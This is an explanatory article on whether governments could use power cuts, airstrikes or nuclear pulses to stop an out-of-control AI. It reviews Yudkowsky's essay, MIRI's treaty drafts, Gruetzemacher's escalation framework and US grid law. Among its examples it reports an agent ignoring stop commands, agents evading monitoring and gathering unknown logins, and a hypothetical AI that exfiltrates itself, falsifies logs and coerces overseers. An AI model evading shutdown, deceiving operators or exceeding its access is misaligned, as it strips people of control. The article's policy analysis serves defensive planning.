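# Military and nuclear force as a last resort against an out-of-control AI

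## The terms, and what an AI needs in order to run

A military last resort against AI is armed force that a state holds in reserve to stop an out-of-control AI system if other measures fail. Some writers call it a backstop. The options under discussion range from cutting off a data centre's electricity, through bombs and missiles, to nuclear explosions high above the ground. Little has been written on the subject. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three emergency measures, one of them nuclear, for RAND, an American research organisation. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, set out a wider scheme for responding to such emergencies and noted that nearly all the most relevant earlier work had appeared within the previous year.

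### What an AI physically is

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Its developer trains it by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time. The finished weights are stored in a file, which does nothing on its own. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and repeatedly combines them with incoming text or images, a process engineers call inference. The usual chips are Nvidia's graphics processors and rival designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

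Running a model requires much more than storing it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. That copy draws no power and can be kept for years. A running copy needs enough chips to hold all the weights in memory at once, a steady supply of electricity, and cooling. It also needs a network link to affect anything outside the building. Someone who steals the weights therefore still has to find hardware to run them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list a safeguard that builds on this, making models that run only on particular hardware, but they rate the idea as lacking even a working prototype.

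It follows that stopping an AI and deleting it are separate acts. When the power goes, the computation stops, but the file stays on the drives, and anyone who restores the power can load it again. (The restarted copy will have lost track of what the earlier one was doing, unless the system had saved those records too.)

To keep running for months or years, an AI would also need someone or something to make and fit replacements for chips and fans that fail. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power supply, factories and autonomous robots. In his account, it would need all five to function globally, but some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. Vermeer likewise supposes that an AI able to threaten all of humanity might be one that can keep running without human maintainers.

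### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts a cluster of buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, so a "site" may include several buildings. In its latest figures, the two largest are Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, and New Carlisle, with 1,037 MW, both in the United States. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone requires. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 per cent. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

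These numbers are rough and go out of date fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart from early November, still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and in second place. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The trend is clearer than any single figure. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

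Such a site consists mostly of chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* tracks one campus's growth. In October 2025, seven buildings held nearly 500,000 of Amazon's chips on roughly 400 MW of power, or about 800 watts per chip, including its share of the server. A year later, an estimated eighteen buildings were in operation, at a capital cost of some $39 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes large arrays of cooling fans, a battery facility and gas turbines that supply the site with its own power.

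A single copy of a model needs far less than this. The big sites exist to train new models and to serve many users at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, one chatbot query uses less electricity than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, while AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Several companies may also share a site. Colossus 2 has three listed users, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One company's model can also run in several places. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million Amazon chips across three American states.

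The locations of the rest of the hardware are only partly known to the public. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. It has since added more, but smaller facilities are harder to find, and together they may account for a large share of the total. The famous developers do not use most of that total. Epoch AI thinks most of it probably goes to work other than frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day.

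### Loss of control and rogue AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control narrowly. The term covers only cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Vermeer's definition of a loss-of-control event is broader. It requires only that AI systems do things their developers and users did not intend, and that they do so "outside human control". It does not specify how hard it must be to regain control. Suppose a model starts deleting a company's records against instructions and continues after being told to stop, and an engineer shuts it down ten minutes later. That may well count as a loss-of-control event under Vermeer's definition, but not under the narrow one, because regaining control took only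 ten minutes. The definitions differ less in practice, because Vermeer considers only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI has spread around the world, or probably will, and presents a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger.

Definitions of loss of control vary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A claim that loss of control is likely, or has already happened, therefore means different things depending on the writer's definition.

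The narrow definition better suits a discussion of armed force. Gruetzemacher adopts it for his own framework because it limits attention to cases that carry catastrophic or existential risk. He also distinguishes between the two cases it covers, those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A response plan is useful only in the first case, which is where a military last resort would belong. In the second, only precautions taken beforehand could have helped.

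Vermeer defines a rogue AI as an AI system responsible for a loss of control. His definition doesn't imply malice. Gruetzemacher uses a rogue AI as his example of adversarial loss of control, where an AI intentionally works to undermine human control. He distinguishes this from accidental loss of control, where, for instance, many systems interact too fast for people to supervise.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require an AI that has the capabilities to undermine human control, tends to use them harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. As of February 2026, the report assessed that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

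### Containment and neutralisation

Containment means stopping a rogue AI from acting and spreading, without necessarily destroying every copy. Gruetzemacher says explicitly that the AI may survive, so long as it can no longer operate freely. Neutralisation means removing the threat for good, so that people can safely turn the power and the networks back on.

The order matters because a society cannot keep up most containment measures for long. If a government cuts off electricity to a region to halt an AI and then restores the power with the AI still on the drives, the AI can run again. Neutralisation may be simple if the trouble was accidental, since disabling whatever mechanism let the systems coordinate might be enough. An adversarial AI could be far harder to remove because it might have left dormant copies on other devices, ready to start when the restrictions lift. Vermeer makes the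 same distinction when he discusses shutting down the internet. He says a shutdown would at best contain a rogue AI, and eradicating it would be a separate task that people would have to coordinate without the internet.

### Four questions that run together

Two people can argue about bombing data centres for some time before they notice that they are picturing different situations. Four things need settling.

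An out-of-control AI may be running at a known site, meaning a data centre or group of data centres that the authorities have identified. Or it may be a widely copied AI, which runs or is stored on many machines whose owners and locations are not all known. A model spread over three American states is still at a known site if the authorities have identified every data centre involved. Much of the published work concerns only one of these situations. Vermeer's study, for example, assumes an AI that has spread or soon will, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

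It also matters which country the building is in. A government has legal powers over a building on its own soil that it lacks over one abroad, and a building in an allied country poses different problems from one in a nuclear-armed rival. Ownership complicates this. One site that Epoch AI tracks, under development in the United Arab Emirates, is owned by an Emirati company but intended for use by OpenAI, an American company. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but he observes that an AI established in several countries would force a choice between coordinating with other governments and violating their sovereignty.

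The means differ greatly in how much they destroy. A power cut may require no force if the site's owner and the electricity company cooperate. A conventional strike hits a building with bombs, missiles or drones. The phrase "nuclear option" can mean either a nuclear strike on a site, which would destroy the data centre and much of what surrounds it, or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). A HEMP comes from a nuclear explosion so high up that the damage on the ground is mainly electrical. The burst of electromagnetic energy sweeps a wide area and may disable electronics and power lines there. Vermeer analyses the HEMP but not the nuclear strike on a site. His other measures, shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI, do not depend on weapons.

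Finally, the aim may be to stop an AI that is already running or to prevent a rival from building one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the second aim. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states would threaten sabotage to keep each other from developing destabilising AI. The threatened project might be entirely under its owner's control, and that could be exactly what the other side fears. The technical task also depends on the aim. Preventing a new model requires restricting training, which today takes very large concentrations of chips. Once a dangerous model exists, Barnett and colleagues point out, attention has to shift to inference, and limits on training become less relevant.

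### Two cases at opposite ends

Suppose a company runs a new model in a single data centre in its home country. Staff notice that the model is taking unauthorised actions and continues after they tell it to stop. To contain it, technicians disconnect the building from outside networks and shut down the servers. If the servers do not respond, the electricity supplier cuts the power and staff turn off the backup generators. To complete the neutralisation, investigators check the network records for any sign that the weights left the building, and the company erases the weights or locks them away. In this case the aim is to stop a running AI at a known site on domestic territory, and the means is a power cut, with no soldiers involved. By the narrow definition this was hardly a loss of control, because the company regained control after losing only some days of business.

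Now suppose instead that the same model's weights were copied out of the data centre weeks before anyone noticed. Copies are running on rented servers in perhaps thirty countries, under the accounts of customers who may not exist. Other copies are stored on drives, drawing no power and producing no traffic. (Whether present systems could spread themselves like this is a separate question of evidence.) Some of the host governments are friendly, one or two are unfriendly and have nuclear weapons, and several do not believe the warnings. Power can still be cut to the original data centre and to any other site that someone identifies, but there is no complete list of sites. Cutting networks might contain the AI by keeping the running copies from working together, but it would not neutralise it, because the stored copies would remain on their drives until somebody found them.

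## The argument for keeping military force in reserve

Force has a possible role somewhere between the company that shuts down its own servers and the AI whose copies sit on unlisted drives in thirty countries. Ordinary measures have failed, or the people in charge of the building refuse to take them, but the AI still depends on something that a weapon could hit. The case for preparing for that situation is scattered over writers with quite different aims. Assembled, and put as strongly as possible, it has six premises:

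1. An AI cannot act without hardware, electricity and networks.
2. Authorities could find these and reach them in time.
3. Force would disable enough of them to stop the AI.
4. The damage from using force would be smaller than the harm it prevented.
5. Other states would not respond with something worse.
6. Officials could know enough, soon enough, to act.

If all six are true, governments should keep force ready for the day when everything else has failed.

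### What makes the premises plausible

The strongest part of the argument is that an AI depends on hardware, since any model is software that needs a physical computer to run. Gruetzemacher concludes from this that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they build their defences on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

Finding the hardware looks feasible because so few companies make it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the most advanced AI, outlines a draft treaty in its *Summary* (2026). It points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML alone makes the machines TSMC uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the conference paper on the same treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose tracing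 existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because a frontier developer needs thousands of expensive chips.

That reasoning is about training, though. The treaty would require monitoring only for clusters larger than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they could just about hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Inspectors who caught every forbidden training run might still miss a copy running on an unmonitored cluster of that size.

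Data centres are large, can't move, and fail without power or cooling. An AI that runs at one site stops when that site goes down, so force would not have to destroy every chip to contain it.

The claim about damage depends on how bad the alternative could be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome on the scale of human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These surveys asked about the future of AI in general, but an official deciding whether to launch an attack would need to know how likely it is that a particular AI is about to cause such a catastrophe.

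Druzin and colleagues also give a reason to act before the science is settled. They borrow the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures when the harm may be irreversible. They use the principle to argue that states must regulate AI, not to justify bombing it. The principle is awkward for advocates of nuclear options in particular, because a nuclear explosion also threatens irreversible harm that nobody can predict with confidence.

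Other governments might hold back because an uncontrolled AI would threaten them too. MIRI says no state has an interest in building superhuman machines that then go rogue. A rival might even be relieved to see the data centre destroyed if it believed the warning, but otherwise it would see an attack on its most valuable industry.

Officials might also know enough, because a catastrophe of this size would be hard to miss. Gruetzemacher suggests that the most extreme incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than milder ones, but he warns that some could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

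### Why the conclusion needs all six

A rough formula shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the AI, left alone, will cause a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that force would prevent it. Call the harm of the catastrophe *H*, the damage from the attack itself *D*, and the expected harm from other states' reactions *R*. Using force makes sense only if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D* + *R*

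The probability that an attack would stop the AI, *q*, depends on the hardware, its location and the effect of the weapon. If the AI has already copied itself beyond reach, *q* is close to zero, and the attack adds its own damage to a catastrophe that happens anyway. The probability that the AI is really out of control, *p*, depends on what officials know. If the alarm is false, they have destroyed a data centre, or blacked out a continent, without preventing any harm.

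Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* is the death of all eight billion people alive and that *D* and *R* together come to 50 million deaths. Force then passes the test whenever *p* × *q* is above about 0.6 per cent. A one-in-ten chance that the attack starts a nuclear war that kills four billion people would add 400 million expected deaths to *R*, and *p* × *q* would have to exceed about 5.6 per cent. For someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, force passes the test in both cases as long as it has a fair chance of working. For everyone else, the decision depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure, and a small error in either could make killing tens of millions of people seem justified.

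The premises also have to be true together, of the same AI and the same weapon. The argument can't combine the low damage of cutting power to one building with the reach of a high-altitude nuclear burst, which affects machines whose locations nobody knows, because no one has an option that offers both.

Keeping force in reserve is easier to justify than using it. An attack is justified only if the premises hold in the case at hand. Preparation is justified if a situation in which they all hold is likely enough to be worth preparing for, provided the preparations are not themselves dangerous.

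### Yudkowsky's essay was about enforcing a ban

The best-known early call for military action against data centres came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large clusters of graphics processors, track every one sold, and lower the permitted amount of computing power over the years as training methods became more efficient.

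He proposed using military force to enforce the agreement. If a country outside it was building a computing cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Nuclear powers in the alliance should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the danger from large training runs.

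The word "rogue" can mislead here. Yudkowsky applied it to a building that breaks the ban, and the building might contain no dangerous AI at all, since the purpose of the strike is to destroy it before it produces one. He held out no hope of fighting a superhuman AI once it existed. In the same TIME essay he compared that contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, and said the likely result was total loss. He also expected a sufficiently intelligent AI not to stay confined to computers for long. On his view, then, bombing the data centre after the AI has escaped would probably fail. His essay is often the first thing people mention in connection with bombing AI, yet it counts against a last resort of that kind when the AI is superhuman. (It leaves more room for one against a weaker system.)

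Enforcing a ban is technically easier in some ways than stopping an out-of-control AI, which could copy itself to another country. A half-built data centre stays in one place, where inspectors can find it. But it is probably in a state that refused to join the agreement, so the risk of retaliation is greater than when a government acts against a site on its own territory.

Many readers took the essay as a call for nuclear attack, or something near it. Vice headlined its article *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied in notes on Twitter on 30 and 31 March that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other country. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His correction matches what he wrote about airstrikes, but the headline has some basis, since he did rank preventing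 extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

In the notes, Yudkowsky also argues that states should announce well in advance what they would attack. Suppose Russia believes that a threat of nuclear retaliation will protect its new AI cluster, while the United States, Britain and China believe the cluster could kill everyone and intend to bomb it regardless. Each side would then enter a war that it expected the other to avoid. Yudkowsky thinks states should announce their intentions even if they are wrong about the danger from AI.

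Yudkowsky also cited a precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. Osirak resembles his proposal in that the target was a single known building that did not yet work. The most important difference for escalation is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and he expected everyone to die.

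### The book and the draft treaties

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XII of a draft treaty on the book's website would let a member state act against any country, member or not, on credible evidence that someone there is developing or about to develop artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task). The article bases this on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and says the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

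Permitted actions range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military attacks on AI hardware, and they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, the assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The duty to limit harm to civilians is looser and applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

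The article also commits members not to treat a measured action under the treaty as a provocation, and not to take reprisals. That could help if one member catches another cheating, but it does not restrain a nuclear-armed state that never joined, the case that most concerned Yudkowsky in his 2023 notes.

Scher and colleagues start from a coalition led by the United States and China. They think it could bring in nearly all other countries or suppress AI development in those that stay out. In its account of that treaty, MIRI keeps the same order of measures, with targeted cyber or military action only "in extremis", and presents the treaty as a way to avoid war. States that understand the danger may attack one another's AI projects with or without a treaty, so it is better for them to have inspections, a procedure for disputes and rules for the use of force.

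The ban would cover much more than systems that might escape. Scher and colleagues propose to prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. That caution makes the use of force harder to justify, because the authorities would be policing ordinary industrial activity and trying to judge where it was heading, with evidence very different from an AI refusing to shut down.

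Critics dispute both how much harm the plan would prevent and how much it might cause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* equates the danger of a single superintelligence with that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If the comparison is right, even a strike that does great harm may be justified. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven. In the reviewer's view, the book does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

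The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, another review, objects that the plan "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". The reviewer asks whether China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. That is a good question, and the draft treaty answers it only if China has joined and agrees that the danger is real.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

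Gruetzemacher's framework starts with an AI that is already out of control, a situation Yudkowsky thought hopeless. People have to stop it without causing more harm than they can bear. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure they could target, ranked roughly by how much harm a shutdown would do to everyone else, from data centres at the lowest to electricity at the highest.

He then sorts the responses into three classes. Each has one set of measures for an adversarial AI and another for accidents.

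| Class | Extent of disruption | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on data centres, networks and robots | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency control of computing |
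| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The measures for accidents are circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and which operators can reset quickly. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors can shut themselves down. Circuit-breakers suit accidents because the trouble ends once the systems stop reinforcing each other's behavior. If something disables the breaker, the systems should disconnect by default.

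An adversarial AI adapts to what people do, so Gruetzemacher wants an escalation ladder of deliberate steps against it, each more severe than the last and each requiring approval from a higher authority. He takes the ladder from Cold War nuclear strategy, but uses it more to keep the response proportionate than to send signals. Officials keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Any place for force in his scheme would be among these steps. Force would be useless against one of his accidental cases, "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over many years until people can no longer run them without it.

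The classes measure how much infrastructure a response disrupts, regardless of how violent it is. Bombing one data centre could count as Class 0 because it disrupts a single facility, even if the data centre is in another country and the bombing starts a war. Gruetzemacher also expects few intermediate cases. He thinks an incident too big for measures at one data centre will probably involve many cooperating or scattered systems, and the response will have to be much larger.

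Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has established itself. A weak system with little access is a nuisance. A swarm of weak systems that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices is hard to eradicate. The worst case is a capable AI that is well established, perhaps with money and physical assets, and has prepared for whatever people will try. Before a capable system reaches that point, there is a brief period, which he calls the self-exfiltration window, when it has just become independent but has not yet spread or secured backup hardware. During this window, it still relies on computers and networks that people can identify.

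The premises about finding the AI and disabling its hardware are strongest during this window. But getting approval from ever-higher authorities takes time, and the window may close before they give it. Gruetzemacher's test for escalating has a similar weakness. Ideally, he says, stronger measures become justified once the incident has done more damage than, roughly, the measures would do. But an AI that spreads quietly would cause little damage until it was too late to stop it.

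Class 2 would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for imminent human disempowerment, the point at which people are about to lose control of their future. He mentions nuclear weapons only in a footnote to this class. If officials can't reach the people who operate the infrastructure controls, he writes, a default protocol may be necessary, and HEMP or nuclear weapons could possibly bring about Class 2 conditions. This suggests that such weapons might be used in place of controls that nobody can operate. He doesn't estimate whether that would work or how many people it would kill. Vermeer's assessment of HEMP provides an analysis.

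Gruetzemacher puts much more effort into making such weapons unnecessary. He suggests, for example, that every large power system should have a physical shutdown under human control that no cyberattack alone could bypass, which would help people disable the AI's hardware without bombing it. He would also prepare food and medical supplies for a long outage, so that a shutdown would kill fewer people and leaders would be more willing to order one. He thinks such preparation could also deter an AI.

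Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, so it offers little support for the premises that officials could know enough to act and that other states would not respond with something worse. He requires extremely high confidence in the evidence before anyone orders Class 2, but concedes that it may be unlikely to come quickly.

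## Stopping an AI at a known site: power cuts and bombs

An AI is easiest to stop when it runs in a building the authorities have already identified, because nobody has to search for the hardware and the damage can in principle be confined to one site. In an appendix on emergency shutdowns, Barnett and colleagues judge that turning off an AI confined to data centres is technically relatively straightforward, but they are unsure whether it would be feasible if the AI had spread to personal computers.

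Their appendix covers four kinds of preparation. Governments would need ways to trace a rogue AI to the machines running it, and ways to slow its spread, such as stricter identity checks by companies that rent out computing power. They would also need last-resort means of shutting it down, and cut-outs in systems such as power grids and stock markets to stop one failure from causing another. Tracing is the least certain of these. Barnett and colleagues think it could be easy if the AI has reached only a few data centres, but effectively impossible in worse cases.

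Governments could do much of the work of locating AI sites in advance. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres regularly or installing controls there, such as switches that disable the chips. However, there is no working prototype of a chip that reports its own location. The researchers want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because it will become harder over time. They grade each measure on its technology alone, so a switch can get the top grade even if no official has the legal right to use it.

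### The operator, then the letter

Usually the person who wants an AI stopped also controls the computer it runs on. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her own AI agent (a program that takes actions on its user's behalf) delete her emails in bulk. The agent ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she shut the program down.

That remedy no longer works once the AI is running on someone else's machines. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, says that an AI that got onto an outside computing service would be beyond its developer's reach. The people paying for the machines might not know it was there, he adds. The problem is smaller at a known site because officials can telephone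 the building's owner, though the owner may refuse or may not believe them.

Sometimes an official letter is enough to get an AI switched off. According to Johnson (2026), in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Mythos*, the US Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two newly released Claude models. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They came back about two and a half weeks later, after the department lifted the restriction. Johnson's newsletter is satirical, so the details call for some caution. Anthropic still controlled its models and chose to comply, so the letter ended the service to customers without anyone cutting the power.

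### Why American officials could not cut the power in time

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers what would happen if the United States concluded tomorrow that an AI had escaped its operator's control and that the only way to stop it was to cut its electricity. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly.

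They use RAND's definition of loss of control, which is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It requires only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They leave out misuse and ordinary breakdowns because in both cases officials can order the AI's owner to act. They also consider only American authority and only the sites where models are in use, which are more numerous and less visible than training sites.

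Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, company deploying the AI | The AI conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from networks, cancelling of logins | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds logins that nobody knows about |
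| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from networks | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of the building | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
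| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Cutting the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. Bombing would be a seventh rung. Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs: in testing, AI agents may have been able to get around monitoring, and they have acquired and used logins their operators didn't know about.

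The upper rungs could fail in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the AI is acting on its own. The AI may have turned the developer's own monitoring and logins against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that an adversarial AI would try to cause all four at once, for instance by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. The probabilities of the four failures therefore shouldn't be multiplied together as if they were independent.

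### The case in the middle

Colgan and colleagues base the argument for a power cut on a moderately dangerous AI that runs on identifiable hardware and that no developer can shut down through software. They do not base it on a threat to civilisation, since they think people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that grave.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where different businesses rent space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the altered model or the machines. Over several weeks, the AI gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates so many logins for itself that no complete list exists, and begins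 extracting payments presented as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the AI is giving it false logs.

In this scenario, the obvious person to call is the building's operator, who could turn off the leased machines and leave the other tenants running. The electricity company matters only if the operator refuses or can't be reached, or if the AI has compromised the operator too. If the operator refuses, a court could still order them to act. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and consider the courts the realistic route when private firms do not cooperate.

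Getting a court order to cut the power takes time, and the AI might copy itself somewhere else before the authorities have one. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), an article about the white paper, explains that the rules for the grid make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer. The rules also date from a time when nothing happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

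The federal government has recently used its emergency powers to keep electricity flowing rather than to cut it off. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) explains that Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Department of Energy to order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency. In May 2025 the department used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open a week before its planned retirement. Other orders relieve the grid by moving large customers to backup power, which leaves their servers running. *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) reported that the department allowed data centres to run on emergency backup power during a heatwave in July 2026. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that another order that October let a distributor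 direct large customers on to their backup supplies.

A determined government might try anyway. Klass and Owen note that state and federal regulators had already found that the Michigan plant was not needed, but the department still declared an emergency. Officials who read the law that broadly might also conclude that it lets them order a disconnection. The utility would then have only hours to decide whether to obey an order that a court might later strike down, and its lawyers would probably want more time.

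Regulators can avoid some of this by writing permission to disconnect data centres into the terms of supply. Oregon's utility commission approved rules in November 2026 that let the utility Pacific Power reduce or cut supply to data centres first when a heatwave or snowstorm overloads the system, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức (2026), in *Oregon buộc trung tâm dữ liệu AI tự trả 100% tiền điện*. Those rules cover electricity shortages, however, so a rogue AI alone would not justify disconnection under them.

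Proposals for a mandatory "kill switch" on advanced AI have support from both American parties and parts of the industry, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The report adds that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and include too little about how to carry out that decision.

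### Data centres are built to survive a power cut

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power can fail, including legal and institutional uncertainties and difficulty physically locating the AI. Officials can have trouble locating it even when they know whose model it is. A model that serves customers from several data centres may be running in any or all of them, and the order has to cover the right buildings.

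Of the ways a power cut could fail to stop an AI, on-site backup power has the clearest evidence. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they had lost their grid connection. In Virginia, a high-voltage line failed in July 2024 and about 70 data centres left the grid. In February 2025 another line there malfunctioned and roughly 40 did the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Christie reprints in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Those 40 had been using more electricity than a million homes. Their equipment detects disturbances on the grid and automatically switches to backup supplies so that the computers keep working.

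Backup power can keep a data centre running for days. After a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. An AI that needed a few hours to copy itself elsewhere would have had plenty of time.

Police could turn back fuel tankers until the backup generators run out. But anyone who controls the site well enough to stop the generators can probably reach the servers too, and then the grid connection hardly matters. Cutting the grid is most useful where the backup power is weak or has already failed.

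A grid power cut would barely affect some of the newest sites, because they generate their own electricity. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a campus in Utah where Caterpillar is installing four gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin's demand. A planned complex in Texas would have four nuclear reactors and three gas plants. In Louisiana, three new gas plants for a Meta data centre belong to the electric utility, so an outside company could turn off the supply. Where the owner of the data centre also owns the power station, officials would have to ask that owner to turn it off.

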